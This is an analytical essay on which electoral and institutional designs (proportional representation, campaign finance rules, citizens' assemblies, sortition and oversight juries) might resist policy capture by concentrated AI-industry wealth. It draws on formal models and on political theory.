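# Which electoral and institutional designs best resist capture by concentrated AI wealth

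## What capture is, and why AI wealth raises the question

In political science, capture means that wealthy or organised interests bend public decisions to their own advantage, against the public interest. Scholars have long looked for it in banking, energy and telecommunications, and artificial intelligence gives them a new industry to study. AI has made a small number of companies, founders and investors very rich within a few years, and some of them spend heavily on politics while governments are still working out how to regulate the technology. To guard against capture, reformers have proposed changing how votes turn into seats, restricting or replacing private money in campaigns, and choosing people for public tasks by lot, which is called sortition.

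### What counts as capture

In *Fighting Power with Power*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg (2021) defines state capture as any case in which public power serves a faction or private actor at the public's expense. This covers everything from apartheid to a single agency that favours the firms it regulates. Bagg thinks the breadth is useful because it brings out what such cases have in common, but the word alone gives little indication of how bad a given case is.

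Lobbying becomes capture when it produces a decision that benefits the lobbyist and leaves the public worse off, so ordinary lobbying often falls outside the definition. A chip company that tells a legislator that an export rule would cost it a billion dollars may be right, and the legislator may need to know. Bagg does not consider concentrated private power bad in itself, and thinks some of it is indispensable for keeping the state in check.

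Capture is broader than bribery, which requires a criminal deal. It may involve no deal and, on Bagg's account, no intention, so a regulator who sincerely believes that the industry's favourite rule is the best one can still be captured. When rich people and the majority want the same policy, its adoption is not evidence of capture, even if a billionaire paid for the campaign. For this reason, studies of whether the rich get their way concentrate on issues where rich and poor disagree.

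Any such definition relies on the phrase "public interest", which is hard to define. Bagg deliberately leaves it open, arguing that people can recognise clear violations without agreeing on a theory. That works for an official who takes money to rig an auction, but less well for AI, where the two sides disagree about whether, say, a licence requirement for powerful models would serve the public. Researchers usually measure how closely policy matches what citizens tell pollsters they want instead. This is a workable substitute, though majorities can be wrong, particularly on technical matters they have had no reason to think about.

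### Five routes of influence

Wealth can influence a public decision in five ways, and protections differ mainly in which of these they block. Three of the five come from Bagg's *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, which describes how powerful private actors shape the conduct of elected and appointed officials.

The most direct route to capture is choosing who holds office. A donor who helps a like-minded candidate win does not need to ask for anything afterwards. Leading the Future, for example, is a super PAC, a US committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It took in $75.1 million from AI industry sources in the 2026 election cycle, according to Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*. Donors can also influence appointed posts indirectly, through whoever makes the appointments.

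Wealthy interests can also put pressure on people already in office by offering or withholding help with their careers. An official who writes safety tests for AI models and hopes to work for a developer in two years has a reason to make the tests easy. The potential financial reward for such a move has grown. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports estimates that nearly all of the AI developer's roughly 5,300 employees became millionaires on paper when it listed its shares in November 2026. Later recruits would not get the early employees' terms, but they would still earn far more than civil servants.

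Capture can occur without any incentive when officials share the social outlook of the wealthy. Officials come disproportionately from privileged groups, and Bagg adds that even a demographically diverse political class would share habits and beliefs that come with the job. In AI policy, an official whose friends and former classmates build models may assume, without noticing, that faster development is good.

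Industry can also gain influence by supplying the information officials use. Bagg describes bureaucrats who must rely on industry for their facts and end up favouring it by default, which scholars call information capture. A regulator deciding which AI models are dangerous enough to need special oversight may have little to go on besides the developers' own test results. Legislators can be even less informed. In *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*, an interview by Gultasli, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper recalled the 2018 hearing at which Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money without charging its users.

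The remaining route is economic, and the political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account in the 1970s. Voters hold governments responsible for jobs and growth, but private owners decide whether to invest, so officials look after business even when no one lobbies them. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, use the term "structural power" for capital's ability to decide where and when to invest, and distinguish it from the instrumental power to lobby and shape debate. A state government that wants to tax data centres must consider that the developer may build in a neighbouring state instead.

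Structural power has limits. Swiss business associations warned that a higher inheritance tax would drive investment away, and voters soundly rejected the tax, but when British firms issued similar warnings about leaving the European Union, their opponents successfully dismissed them as "Project Fear". Firms and governments also depend on each other. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) gives the example of Ireland, whose governments had to consider the demands of Silicon Valley firms while those firms came to depend on Irish tax policy and on Irish support in EU negotiations. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks despite their size, but kept courting German carmakers because they had a place in the country's plan for growth.

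### Quiet politics

How well these routes work depends considerably on public attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) argued that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue. When few voters care, politicians have little reason to learn the subject, business has the expertise they lack, and both find it convenient to settle the rules in private. When many voters care, politicians also hear from other groups and worry about appearing to favour business. In Switzerland, executive pay drew little public attention until the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001 and people learned what its managers had earned. In 2013, 67.9% of voters approved an initiative against "fat-cat" salaries, despite opposition from business.

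Culpepper argues that corporate managers get their influence from lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, and much less from campaign donations. He studied fights over corporate control in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, so the finding may not apply to American elections, where donors can spend far more freely. But if it holds even in part, a country could remove all private money from its campaigns and still leave much of business's influence over technical rules in place.

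Many AI rules are of this technical kind. Few voters will ever hold a view on how much computing power should bring a model under a safety law, what a safety test has to measure, or how soon a company must report an incident. Voters can more easily form a view on data centres, which are large buildings in particular places. Residents worry that they will push up electricity prices, and Culpepper says in his interview with Gultasli that the public can attach the dispute to a familiar face, such as that of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He also observes that large majorities favour some form of AI regulation but that meaningful regulation has not followed. People can tell a pollster they favour regulation without caring enough to vote on it.

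Scandals can draw public attention suddenly, and Culpepper compares them to earthquakes. His example is American food hygiene. Around 200 bills on it failed between 1880 and 1900, then Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* exposed the meatpackers in 1906 and federal regulation followed. He thinks such moments interrupt business dominance only temporarily, and they lead to lasting law only if someone has a reform ready. Public attention can also help business. According to a study that Morgan and Ibsen cite, German banks campaigned publicly against EU capital requirements, persuaded smaller firms and unions that credit was at stake, and got the requirements loosened.

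### How concentrated AI wealth is, and what its owners want

UBS counted just over 3,300 billionaires in its 2026 report, with a combined $19.7 trillion (Hong, 2026, *There are now a record 3,300 billionaires in the world*). It classed 440 of them as "moonshot" billionaires, who put large sums into risky new technologies. These 440 hold $5.6 trillion, or 28.4% of all billionaire wealth, and AI accounts for nearly 40% of that $5.6 trillion, or more than $2 trillion. Their fortunes have grown by 19.3% a year since 2020, more than twice the rate for billionaires in general. *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, across all industries, just 29 people hold more than a quarter of billionaire wealth, up from 7% in 2017.

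AI wealth and computing power are also concentrated in a few companies. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and the chipmaker Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion. The listing left each of Anthropic's seven founders with more than $20 billion, and its staff held shares and options worth over $270 billion. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power from these firms and other cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

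The stock market may be the clearest indicator of how much governments depend on investment. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, found that 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms. The list is broad and includes eight utilities. Still, a government that frightened AI investors would now put a large part of the country's pension savings at risk.

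Much of this wealth exists only at current share prices. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, lost $196 billion in about a year after briefly becoming the world's richest person, according to Bloomberg figures cited by the Chinese financial reporter 杨 in *今年只有科技富豪在赚钱*. A fall in the market would shrink these fortunes but leave in place any laws their owners had already obtained.

Those owners have a stake in policies on safety testing and legal liability for AI models, the use of copyrighted work in training, chip exports, permits and electricity for data centres, competition, and taxes. California scheduled a November 2026 vote on a wealth tax on its billionaires, and several other states were discussing new taxes on the rich.

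AI industry sources gave more than $207 million to 851 federal recipients in the 2026 cycle, by Citation Needed's count, and some of it went to opposing camps. Leading the Future favours lighter regulation, while Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC support candidates who want stricter safeguards. The size of the spending therefore cannot by itself prove capture. Its direction cannot either, because a large company may welcome a strict rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Proving capture requires evidence that a decision changed and that the public was worse off as a result. A lack of spending does not rule capture out, because an official's outlook, information and fear of losing investment can all lead them to favour the industry without any donation.

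### The four designs

Proportional representation (PR) is a family of electoral rules that give parties seats roughly in proportion to their votes, usually by electing several members from each district. The alternative is a majoritarian system, which usually has one seat per district and gives the largest party a greater share of seats than of votes. Suppose three parties have 42%, 35% and 23% support in every one of 100 districts. Under PR they would get about 42, 35 and 23 seats. Under the British rule, the candidate with the most votes wins each district, so the largest party would take all 100. Real support is never so even, but a majoritarian system still tends to favor the largest party, and elections are decided in a limited number of close districts, where a donor's money can have a large effect. PR usually produces coalition governments, so a donor may have to win over several parties,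 or perhaps only a small party that the coalition needs to govern.

Campaign finance rules regulate political money directly. A contribution limit caps what a donor may give to a candidate, party or committee, and a spending limit caps what a candidate, party or outside group may spend on a campaign. Some countries ban certain donors, such as corporations or foreigners. Disclosure rules allow donations but require campaigns to name the source, in the hope that voters or journalists will react. Public funding gives candidates an alternative to rich donors, through grants to parties, public money that matches small donations, or democracy vouchers, which are publicly funded coupons that residents give to candidates of their choice.

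A citizens' assembly is a group of citizens, chosen by lot and usually balanced to match the population on traits such as age, sex and region, that studies an issue and makes recommendations. Members typically meet over several weekends, hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the issue in small groups and vote. Elected politicians normally make the final decision. Because members arrive knowing little about the subject, much depends on the steering body, the organisers, experts and facilitators who set the agenda, witnesses and procedure.

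Classical Athens filled many public offices by lot, a practice called sortition, and the late medieval Italian republics used lotteries to stop any one faction from rigging the choice of officials. Some modern advocates of sortition would replace an elected legislature with one chosen by lot, or add a second chamber chosen the same way. Bagg prefers the oversight jury, a small body chosen by lot that reviews a particular decision or official but does not write laws. Such a jury might sit for a few days to judge whether an agency favoured a company when it approved a merger.

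The test for each of these designs is which route of influence it closes and which route donors and companies would use instead. A donor who reaches the limit on gifts to a candidate can give to a super PAC or fund a research institute whose reports legislators read. Donors can't buy seats in a citizens' assembly on AI, so a company that wanted to sway one would do better to get its own scientists onto the witness list.

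## What formal models predict about electoral systems and money

Economists and political scientists use formal models to study how far voting rules can protect a country against the influence of money. They specify what voters, parties and donors want, assume that everyone acts rationally to get it, and derive the result. These models can show what has to be true for a rule to help, but not how much money matters in a real country. Of four influential models, two give reasons to prefer proportional representation (PR) and one gives a reason to prefer majoritarian rules. In the fourth, the choice of rule makes little difference.

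### Why voters keep a corrupt party

*Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* (Myerson, 1999) restates Myerson's 1993 model of parties that profit from office. Half the voters want a Left policy and half want a Right one. Each side has an old, corrupt party (L1 and R1) and a new, clean one (L2 and R2), and everyone knows which parties are corrupt. Each seat that a corrupt party wins costs all voters the same amount. The side that wins a majority of seats sets policy, so voters want a majority for their own side and as few corrupt legislators as possible.

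Suppose the election uses plurality voting, as in Britain, and a left-wing voter expects everyone else to stick with L1 and R1. A single ballot will matter only if those two are almost tied, and in that case a vote for L2 helps R1. Even a voter who minds corruption more than policy should therefore vote for L1. Other voters reason the same way, so they stick with L1 and R1 as expected. Everyone would be better off if they all moved to the clean parties together, but they would need leaders to coordinate the move, and their current leaders run L1 and R1.

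PR removes this fear, at least if the whole country votes as one large district. A voter who switches from L1 to L2 leaves the Left's total seats unchanged and slightly reduces the number of corrupt legislators, so switching is the best choice whatever other voters do.

Myerson explains that a district with M seats usually supports at most M + 1 serious parties, so in a three-seat district a fifth party faces the wasted-vote problem again. A legal threshold, such as Germany's 5% of the vote, also hinders new parties. Myerson suggests that districts of about 20 seats would exclude similarly small parties but let a newcomer start with a local campaign.

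Approval voting, like PR, is a remedy for corruption in this theory. People may vote for as many candidates as they like, so a supporter of L1 can also vote for L2 without helping R1. *Bipolar Multicandidate Elections with Corruption* (Myerson 2006) found that, among a wide class of rules for electing a single winner, only approval voting both deterred corruption and followed the majority on policy.

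The model applies to capture if "corruption" includes favours to donors that cost the public something. In that case, its assumption that voters know exactly how corrupt each party is looks generous, because a favour to an AI company may be a single clause about reporting deadlines that voters don't notice. The model also generously assumes that the clean party, L2, stays clean, although a donor could approach it as soon as it had enough seats to be useful. Under PR, however, another clean party, L3, could then challenge L2.

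### What a donor has to pay

Grossman and Helpman (1994) focus on donors in *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics*. In their model, two parties compete for seats. The parties have fixed positions on ideological issues such as abortion, but will adjust their positions on other issues, including much economic policy, to win votes or money. Informed voters compare the platforms, while uninformed voters respond to campaign spending. An interest group lets each party understand that the group's contribution will depend on the party's platform.

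Let α be the share of voters who are uninformed, and D the harm that the donor's policy does to the average informed voter, compared with the policy that would suit that voter best. Let f measure how readily informed voters switch parties when a policy harms them, and h how readily uninformed voters switch in response to campaign money. Adopting the donor's policy costs a party (1 − α)fD of the vote, and a contribution of C wins back αhC. The smallest contribution the party will accept is therefore

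C = (1 − α)fD / (αh).

Suppose 60% of voters are informed and the policy would drive away 2% of them, or 1.2% of all voters. If each $1 million of campaign spending wins over 0.5% of the uninformed, or 0.2% of all voters, the donor must pay $6 million to offset the loss. If only 40% of voters are informed, the party loses 0.8% of all voters and each $1 million wins back 0.3%, so the donor must pay about $2.7 million.

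In equilibrium, each party behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the donor's welfare and that of informed voters. The donor gets more weight when more voters are uninformed or advertising works better. The party that is likelier to win receives more money and moves its platform further towards what the donor wants, because that platform is likelier to become law. With several interest groups, every organised group gets equal weight. If every voter belonged to exactly one group, the groups' efforts could cancel out and leave the policy that is best for the public. AI policy doesn't meet this condition, because the companies are organised but the people whom a future model might harm don't yet know who they are.

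Grossman and Helpman assume that parties win seats in proportion to votes, so their model does not compare electoral systems. In the main version, winning more seats makes a party more likely to pass its platform but does not guarantee it. In an appendix, the majority party always passes its platform, and each party tries to maximise its chance of winning a majority. Both versions lead to the same policies if the two parties are equally popular and the interest groups' members are a negligible share of voters. If the model is right, proportional representation alone would do little to limit donors' influence, because parties could still use donations to win back the votes they lose by granting favours. A contribution limit would do more. With a limit of $1 million, the donor in the first example could buy only a favour that lost the party at most 0.2% of the vote, unless the donor found a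 way around the limit.

### Which side the middle class joins

Iversen and Soskice (2006), in *Electoral Institutions and the Politics of Coalitions*, model why some democracies redistribute more than others, without including donors. They divide voters into three classes of equal size: poor, middle and rich. The state can collect nothing from the poor, something from the middle class (say, 3) and more from the rich (say, 12). They assume that no government gives a richer class a larger net benefit than a poorer one.

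Under PR each class has its own party, none has a majority, and the middle-class party picks a partner. If it joins the poor, the two collect 15 and take 7.5 each, which leaves the middle class 4.5 ahead after its own tax of 3. If it joins the rich, the partners must give the poor as much as the middle class gains under the fairness rule, and the middle class ends up only 3 ahead, so its party joins the poor.

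In the model, a majoritarian system has two parties, one for the poor and middle classes and one for the middle class and the rich. To win, both promise the middle class's favourite policy, taxing the rich 12 and splitting the money with the poor, which leaves the middle class 6 better off. But either party's more extreme wing may take over after the election. If the poor take over the centre-left party, the middle class pays 3 and gets nothing back. If the rich take over the centre-right party, they abolish taxes and transfers, and the middle class breaks even. If each leader has an 80% chance of keeping the promise, the centre-left party is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 3 = 4.2 to a middle-class voter and the centre-right party is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8.

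The centre-right party therefore wins more often. Before the campaign begins, its chance of winning is ½(1 + 1/(1 + τ)), where τ is half of what the state can take from the rich, divided by what it can take from the middle class. Here τ is 2, so the chance is two in three. Iversen and Soskice report that governments since 1945 fit this pattern.

Jusko (2006), in *The Political Representation of Low-Income Citizens*, reworked the model without assuming that majoritarian rules produce two parties. If so few poor people vote that the rich outnumber all other voters, the party of the rich wins under both majoritarian rules and PR, and nothing is redistributed. If the poor are concentrated in certain districts, their party can win seats even under plurality voting, and the middle class joins it as it would under PR. The poor can gain from PR when turnout is fairly even and they are spread across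 the country.

The fairness assumption is a more serious problem when using the model to study capture. It means the rich can at best stop paying taxes and can never use the state to take money from everyone else, as often happens in capture. Iversen and Soskice defend it as an accurate description of rich democracies, where a free press, unions and the right to protest help poorer people resist. Concentrated wealth might weaken some of those protections, and the model cannot represent that.

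### How seats multiply votes

In 2002 the political scientists Ronald Rogowski and Mark Kayser argued that proportional representation makes politicians favour producers more. *Electoral Systems and Consumer Power* (Chang, Kayser and colleagues, 2010) develops the argument from older work on regulation by the economists George Stigler and Sam Peltzman. Regulation can raise an industry's prices above the competitive level, which increases profits until prices reach what a monopolist would charge. Producers can reward politicians with money as well as votes, while consumers have only votes. Politicians choose a price between the competitive and monopoly levels, and how far they favour consumers depends on how many seats they would lose if dissatisfied consumers voted against them.

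The "cube law", an old rule of thumb for two-party elections, gives a sense of the size of the effect. Tufte (1973), in *The Relationship between Seats and Votes in Two-Party Systems*, sets out the formula. If V is a party's share of the votes and S its share of the seats, then

S/(1 − S) = (V/(1 − V))³.

A party with 51% of the vote has vote odds of 51 to 49, or about 1.04. Cubing that gives seat odds of about 1.13, or 53% of the seats. So near an even split, each additional percentage point of the vote adds about three points of seats, compared with one under exact PR. The two rules compare as follows in a legislature of 600 seats.

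| Share of votes | Seats under exact PR | Seats under the cube law |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 300 |
| 49% | 294 | 282 |
| 48% | 288 | 264 |
| 45% | 270 | 212 |

Suppose a donor wants a favour that would lose a party one point of the vote, and the party's leaders would give up each seat for $1 million. The party would lose 6 seats under PR and 18 under the cube law, so the favour would cost the donor $6 million under PR and $18 million under the cube law. The multiplier is smaller when elections are lopsided. At 60% of the vote, a further point adds only about 2.2 points to a party's share of seats.

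Tufte tested the cube law on seven sets of elections and it fitted only the British ones. A one-point gain in vote share brought a gain of about 2.8 points in seat share in Britain and about two in the United States, with a range from 1.3 to 3.7 across the systems he studied. At the American rate, the favour would cost about $12 million, still twice the price under PR. *Electoral Systems and Real Prices around the World*, another chapter by Chang and colleagues, reports that consumer prices are indeed lower in rich countries with majoritarian rules.

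However, majoritarian rules raise the price only if politicians want the money for something other than votes, such as a comfortable job after leaving office. If a party spends the money on advertising, a majoritarian system multiplies the votes it wins back as well as the votes it loses. The factor of three appears on both sides of Grossman and Helpman's calculation and cancels out, so the donor pays the same under either rule.

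Majoritarian rules may even lower the price of influence, because a donor can concentrate advertising in close districts while the offended voters are spread across the whole country. The economists Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini similarly point out that a party can win a majority of seats with just over 25% of the vote, by taking just over half the votes in just over half the districts, and can therefore neglect everyone else.

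Rickard (2012), in *Electoral Systems, Voters' Interests and Geographic Dispersion*, reconciles the two views through geography. Under plurality voting, politicians have most reason to favour an industry whose workers are concentrated in districts they need to win. Rickard's example is the 30% tariff on steel that the United States imposed in 2002 to try to win seats in Ohio and Pennsylvania. If an industry's workers are scattered, they have more influence under PR, because a vote counts the same wherever it is cast. This reasoning applies to workers' votes, and AI companies employ few voters relative to their wealth. A new data centre in a close district could create local support for them, or local opposition.

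### An imagined AI liability bill

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill to make AI developers pay for serious harm their models cause. A few rich companies oppose it, and most voters mildly favour it but know little about it.

In Grossman and Helpman's model, the companies should be able to stop the bill cheaply. If only 5% of voters follow the issue, a party that drops the bill and loses a fifth of those voters loses one point of the vote. At the earlier figure for advertising, it could win that point back for about $2.1 million. The companies would make the same kind of offer to both parties, and the bill would probably fail under either electoral system.

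Rogowski and Kayser's argument matters once voters are angry. Suppose an AI system causes a disaster, and a party that blocked the bill would lose three points of the vote to its rival. From an even split, that is 18 seats out of 600 under PR and more than 50 under the cube law, so a party in a majoritarian system has far more reason to pass the bill. Before the disaster, hardly anyone would have changed their vote over the bill, so the party would have lost almost no seats, even with the cube law roughly tripling the loss.

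Angry voters also need another party to vote for. If both big parties have taken the companies' money, voters who leave one for the other gain nothing on liability, so neither party needs to fear them. Myerson's model deals with this case. Under PR, a new party could copy an old party's policies, promise to refuse AI money and support the bill, and voters could move to it without helping the other side. Under plurality voting, they would probably stay with their old party.

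Iversen and Soskice's model is relevant to the bill only because it predicts what kind of government would be in power to consider it. A liability law transfers money from the companies' owners to people harmed by their models, so a coalition of the middle class and the poor, which proportional representation makes more likely, should be more willing to pass one. But middle-class voters whose pensions are invested in AI shares might see themselves as owners.

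The models reach different conclusions largely because they cover different routes of influence. Two of them (Grossman and Helpman; Rogowski and Kayser) cover pressure on politicians, and the other two (Myerson; Iversen and Soskice) cover who gets into office. PR makes a captured party easier to replace, while majoritarian rules can make capturing a party more expensive, so a country that changes its system may gain one protection and lose the other. None of the four models covers influence through shared outlook, expert information or the state's dependence on investment. A legislator who trusts the developers' account of the risks, for example, would vote against the bill under any electoral system.

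### What the models leave out

Myerson found a flaw in his own case for PR. Italy had moved away from PR in response to corruption, which his model implied was a mistake, and this led him to doubt his assumption about coalitions. In the model, a clean party's seats have as much influence over policy as a corrupt party's. But corrupt parties would compromise on almost anything else before they shared power with a partner that threatened their profits. A small clean party would then stay in opposition, and a vote for it would be wasted even under PR. Myerson came to see some advantage in having two large parties, at least one of which must be in any government. Either could win votes by being cleaner than the other, as long as they did not agree to avoid the subject of corruption.

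Coalitions can also give a donor a cheaper target. Suppose two large parties hold 46 seats each and a small one holds 8. Unless the large parties govern together, the small party decides which of them takes office, and it can make dropping the liability bill a condition of its support. A donor would then need to win over only the small party. In a model by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks that Myerson describes, strategic voting produces such a party. The largest party gets the first chance to form a government, so moderates vote for whichever big party they dislike less, and the centre party shrinks until it risks losing all its seats. If there were several small parties, each large party could look for another partner, and the donor might have to win over more than one of them.

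The effects of PR depend on the number of seats per district and on how much say voters have over which candidates fill them, according to the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago. With closed lists, the party decides the order in which its candidates take seats, so a donor has little reason to fund individual candidates and good reason to court the leaders who write the list. With open lists, voters choose among candidates of the same party, so those candidates also compete with one another and each has a use for their own campaign money.

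The models also leave out primaries, in which American voters choose a party's candidate. In principle, primaries offer a way out of Myerson's trap, because left-wing voters can replace a corrupt candidate with a clean one before the right-wing party is on the ballot. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Why Rational Anticorruption Voters Might Not Support the Anticorruption Candidate* applies his model to Zephyr Teachout's 2014 primary challenge to the governor of New York, though it concedes that the fit is imperfect. Teachout had little chance against a well-funded incumbent. Primary voters may also pass over a clean candidate who looks likely to lose the general election. Donors can use primaries too, by threatening to fund a challenger against any legislator who votes for the liability bill.

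## Arguments for and against choosing decision-makers by lot

The formal models of electoral systems all assume that voters choose who governs. Supporters of sortition think elections themselves are the problem, and would choose some or all decision-makers at random. Their opponents reply that wealthy interests would wait for the draw and then approach the people selected.

### The case for a lottery

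Landa and Pevnick, in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, reject the argument for a lottery but set it out clearly. Candidates win elections by standing out, which takes money or rich backers. Nearly half the members of the US Congress were worth more than $1 million by the count they cite, and more than half were lawyers or bankers. Once in office, politicians make hundreds of decisions, and each voter has only one vote to judge them all. People chosen by lot have no campaign to finance and don't need donors to win a second term. They should also resemble the population and share its interests. A body chosen by lot should therefore be harder for the rich to capture.

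The philosopher Alexander Guerrero (2021), in *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, argues that elections fail to prevent capture because voters know too little to hold officials accountable. To hold a legislator responsible for blocking an AI liability bill, a voter has to know how the legislator voted, understand the bill and judge whether it was good. Few voters know all this, and they have little reason to find out, because a single vote almost never decides an election. Guerrero expects powerful interests to capture any official voters cannot check this way.

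Bagg cites a more abstract argument by the political theorist Peter Stone. Any procedure that lets good reasons influence a choice, such as a candidate's competence, also lets in bad ones, such as a donor's preference. A lottery excludes both, so it makes sense when keeping out the bad reasons is worth the loss of the good ones.

Guerrero would replace Congress with about 30 legislatures chosen by lot, each responsible for one area such as energy, health, or science and technology. Each would have 300 members serving three-year terms, with 100 replaced every year. In each session, the members would set an agenda, hear from experts, activists and people affected, consult the public, and then draft and vote on laws. In his 2024 book *Lottocracy*, he instead proposes 20 legislatures of 450 members, which keeps the total at 9,000.

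Members of a single-subject legislature could learn their subject much better than they could learn 30, and Guerrero argues that no subject would be neglected while the public was focused on another. This would help with the technical rules that business now settles in private, because the legislature for science and technology would keep working on AI after newspapers stopped covering it.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore instead proposes a single national assembly, chosen by lot, that can legislate on everything. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she also proposes ways for anyone else to contribute, including online. Guerrero objects that people who volunteer for politics are very unlike those who don't, so open participation could bring back the inequality that the lottery removed.

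A general assembly does avoid the need to divide issues among single-issue legislatures. AI policy includes electricity for data centres, chip exports, copyright and product safety, which might belong to four different legislatures, and someone would have to decide which of them handled a bill and how to share limited money among them. Bagg thinks these allocation decisions may be the most consequential of all, and that organisers would make them behind the scenes. Guerrero's book proposes further assemblies to coordinate the legislatures, but companies would then have reason to court those as well.

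### Approaching the winners

A lottery prevents donors from choosing who holds office, but Landa and Pevnick argue that it could make officeholders easier to pressure. If a trade group becomes known for giving well-paid jobs to former members of the assembly, current members will understand that they could get one too, even without an explicit offer. Elected politicians who serve donors too openly may lose the next election, but this risk doesn't deter members chosen by lot, who will leave office anyway and have only one chance to profit from it.

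In *Against Lottocracy* (2018), the philosopher Lachlan Umbers also doubts that lotteries would improve policy. Umbers argues that elections give politicians strong reasons to find out what citizens want and to be at least minimally competent, and that a lottery provides neither. Landa and Pevnick similarly argue that members of any small legislature have a reason to study the issues because they have real influence over the result, but that this influence is dangerous without the incentive elections provide to use it for the public.

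The AI industry could afford to reward legislators with jobs after they leave office. A majority of a 450-member legislature is 226 people. Giving each of them a job worth $1 million would cost a group of companies $226 million, not much more than the $207 million that AI industry sources gave to federal recipients in the 2026 election cycle. Hiring 226 former legislators would attract attention, but the companies might need only a reputation for hiring some of them.

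Guerrero proposes several safeguards against this. Members could not have contact with interested parties outside the official process, or accept money or other benefits from them before or after serving. They would agree to monitoring, and their salary would depend on keeping to the rules. In his 2021 version the salary is around $500,000 a year, so a member would have $1.5 million to lose over a full term. In his 2024 book the suggested minimum is $100,000 a year, or 1.1 times a member's usual income if that is higher. At the minimum, a member would have only $300,000 to lose, which is a weak deterrent when an AI company can offer shares worth far more.

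A review of the book in Boston Review argues that elected legislatures could adopt the same safeguards. They could pay their members more and restrict the jobs they take afterwards. A ban on contact would be much harder to apply to politicians, who have to meet donors, campaigners and voters to win, so the lottery keeps some advantage. But Guerrero also wants his legislators to consult activists and affected groups at several stages, and an AI company would count as an affected group.

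Severe penalties also discourage people from serving. Landa and Pevnick expect that those who still accept would be less afraid of risk, fonder of fame or more interested in politics than those who refuse. Even if members resembled the population, they could still vote themselves generous salaries and pensions, because once in office they have interests that other citizens don't share.

Companies could also try to persuade the whole public before the draw. Guerrero thinks this would achieve less than it does in elections, because advertising can make a candidate likeable, but companies can't use it to tell future legislators how to write a particular law. Landa and Pevnick answer that companies would instead promote broad ideologies, such as the belief that regulation holds back progress, and that the people drawn would bring these into the legislature. There has been no direct test, because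 no modern country has replaced its elected legislature with one chosen by lot.

### Dependence on staff and experts

Even an honest member would have to learn the subject from someone. People chosen by lot would start with less knowledge than experienced politicians and leave office sooner. Landa and Pevnick therefore expect them to rely heavily on civil servants or lobbyists. Officials who disliked a new policy could also delay it until the members' terms ran out. Longer terms would make members more knowledgeable and independent of officials, but would probably increase capture by companies, which would have more time to build relationships with them.

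Bagg, citing Umbers, predicts that the staff who facilitate a legislature chosen by lot would be extremely powerful, and that concentrated interests would make extraordinary efforts to capture them. Bagg does think most people can handle complex political questions under good conditions, but expects that mastering legislation would take them years.

To protect the choice of experts, Guerrero would set high professional requirements, make experts disclose their funding and employers, and draw the speakers at random from those who qualified. A company would then have to win over a whole academic field to be sure of the testimony. That would be hard in most subjects but easier in AI, where the companies employ many of the leading researchers. If half the qualified experts had ties to the industry, then on average half the speakers would too. Disclosure would reveal those ties to members, but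 it would not supply an independent expert who knew as much about the newest models.

Boston Review argues that the legislatures' method of choosing topics has a similar weakness. Under the book's plan, advocacy groups and citizens' groups submit proposals, and members choose among them. An industry that feared regulation could submit many proposals on other matters. Members would also be guided by a poll of citizens who had spent a week following discussion of the final proposals. Few people could take a week off work for this, and a company could easily find people who would.

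### What other citizens would lose

Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati object in *The Lottocratic Mentality* that citizens outside the chosen body would lose their control over government. In Boston Review's account of their argument, people who vote for a party also choose a programme, and a change of governing party has large and fairly predictable effects on policy. Under Guerrero's federal design, about 99.997% of citizens at any given time would have no vote on policy or on who makes it, and although they could protest or petition, they could not remove anyone.

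According to *Lottocracy*, Greene's (2026) review of the book, Guerrero replies that a single vote has almost no chance of changing an election, while his system would give each citizen about a 12% chance of serving at some point in their life. That figure must include state and local bodies, because the federal ones would take only 3,000 new members a year.

Another defence is that a random sample can represent people who never chose it. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this "indicative" representation. If a randomly chosen group studies an AI bill and supports it, that suggests other citizens would have supported it if they had studied it too. But this inference holds only if the group is representative and the evidence it heard was fair. If a company had influenced the evidence, the result would show only what people think after hearing the company's case.

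Lafont and Urbinati's worry about control is closely tied to political parties, which might disappear without elections. *Constituency Juries* (2025) argues that losing parties would help the rich, because parties give legislators a source of expertise besides lobbyists and civil servants, and can organise many people behind a reform. It is hard to imagine the welfare state without parties. Greene adds that mass movements would have no obvious way to turn their demands into law.

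In Myerson's model, voters escape a corrupt party by moving to a clean one, and a pure lottery would remove that remedy. Boston Review points out that a citizen who wanted to follow 20 legislatures would need an organisation that shared her general priorities, much like a party. AI companies already have policy staff who could follow all 20, so they would lose much less than ordinary citizens if parties declined. Parties can also be captured, as *Constituency Juries* acknowledges.

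### Oversight juries

Bagg agrees with Guerrero that a lottery weakens influence through selection, pressure and shared outlook. He thinks choosing lawmakers by lot would waste this advantage, because lawmaking is so open-ended that members must depend on whoever trains them. His alternative, the oversight jury, would answer a narrow question that its members could understand within days.

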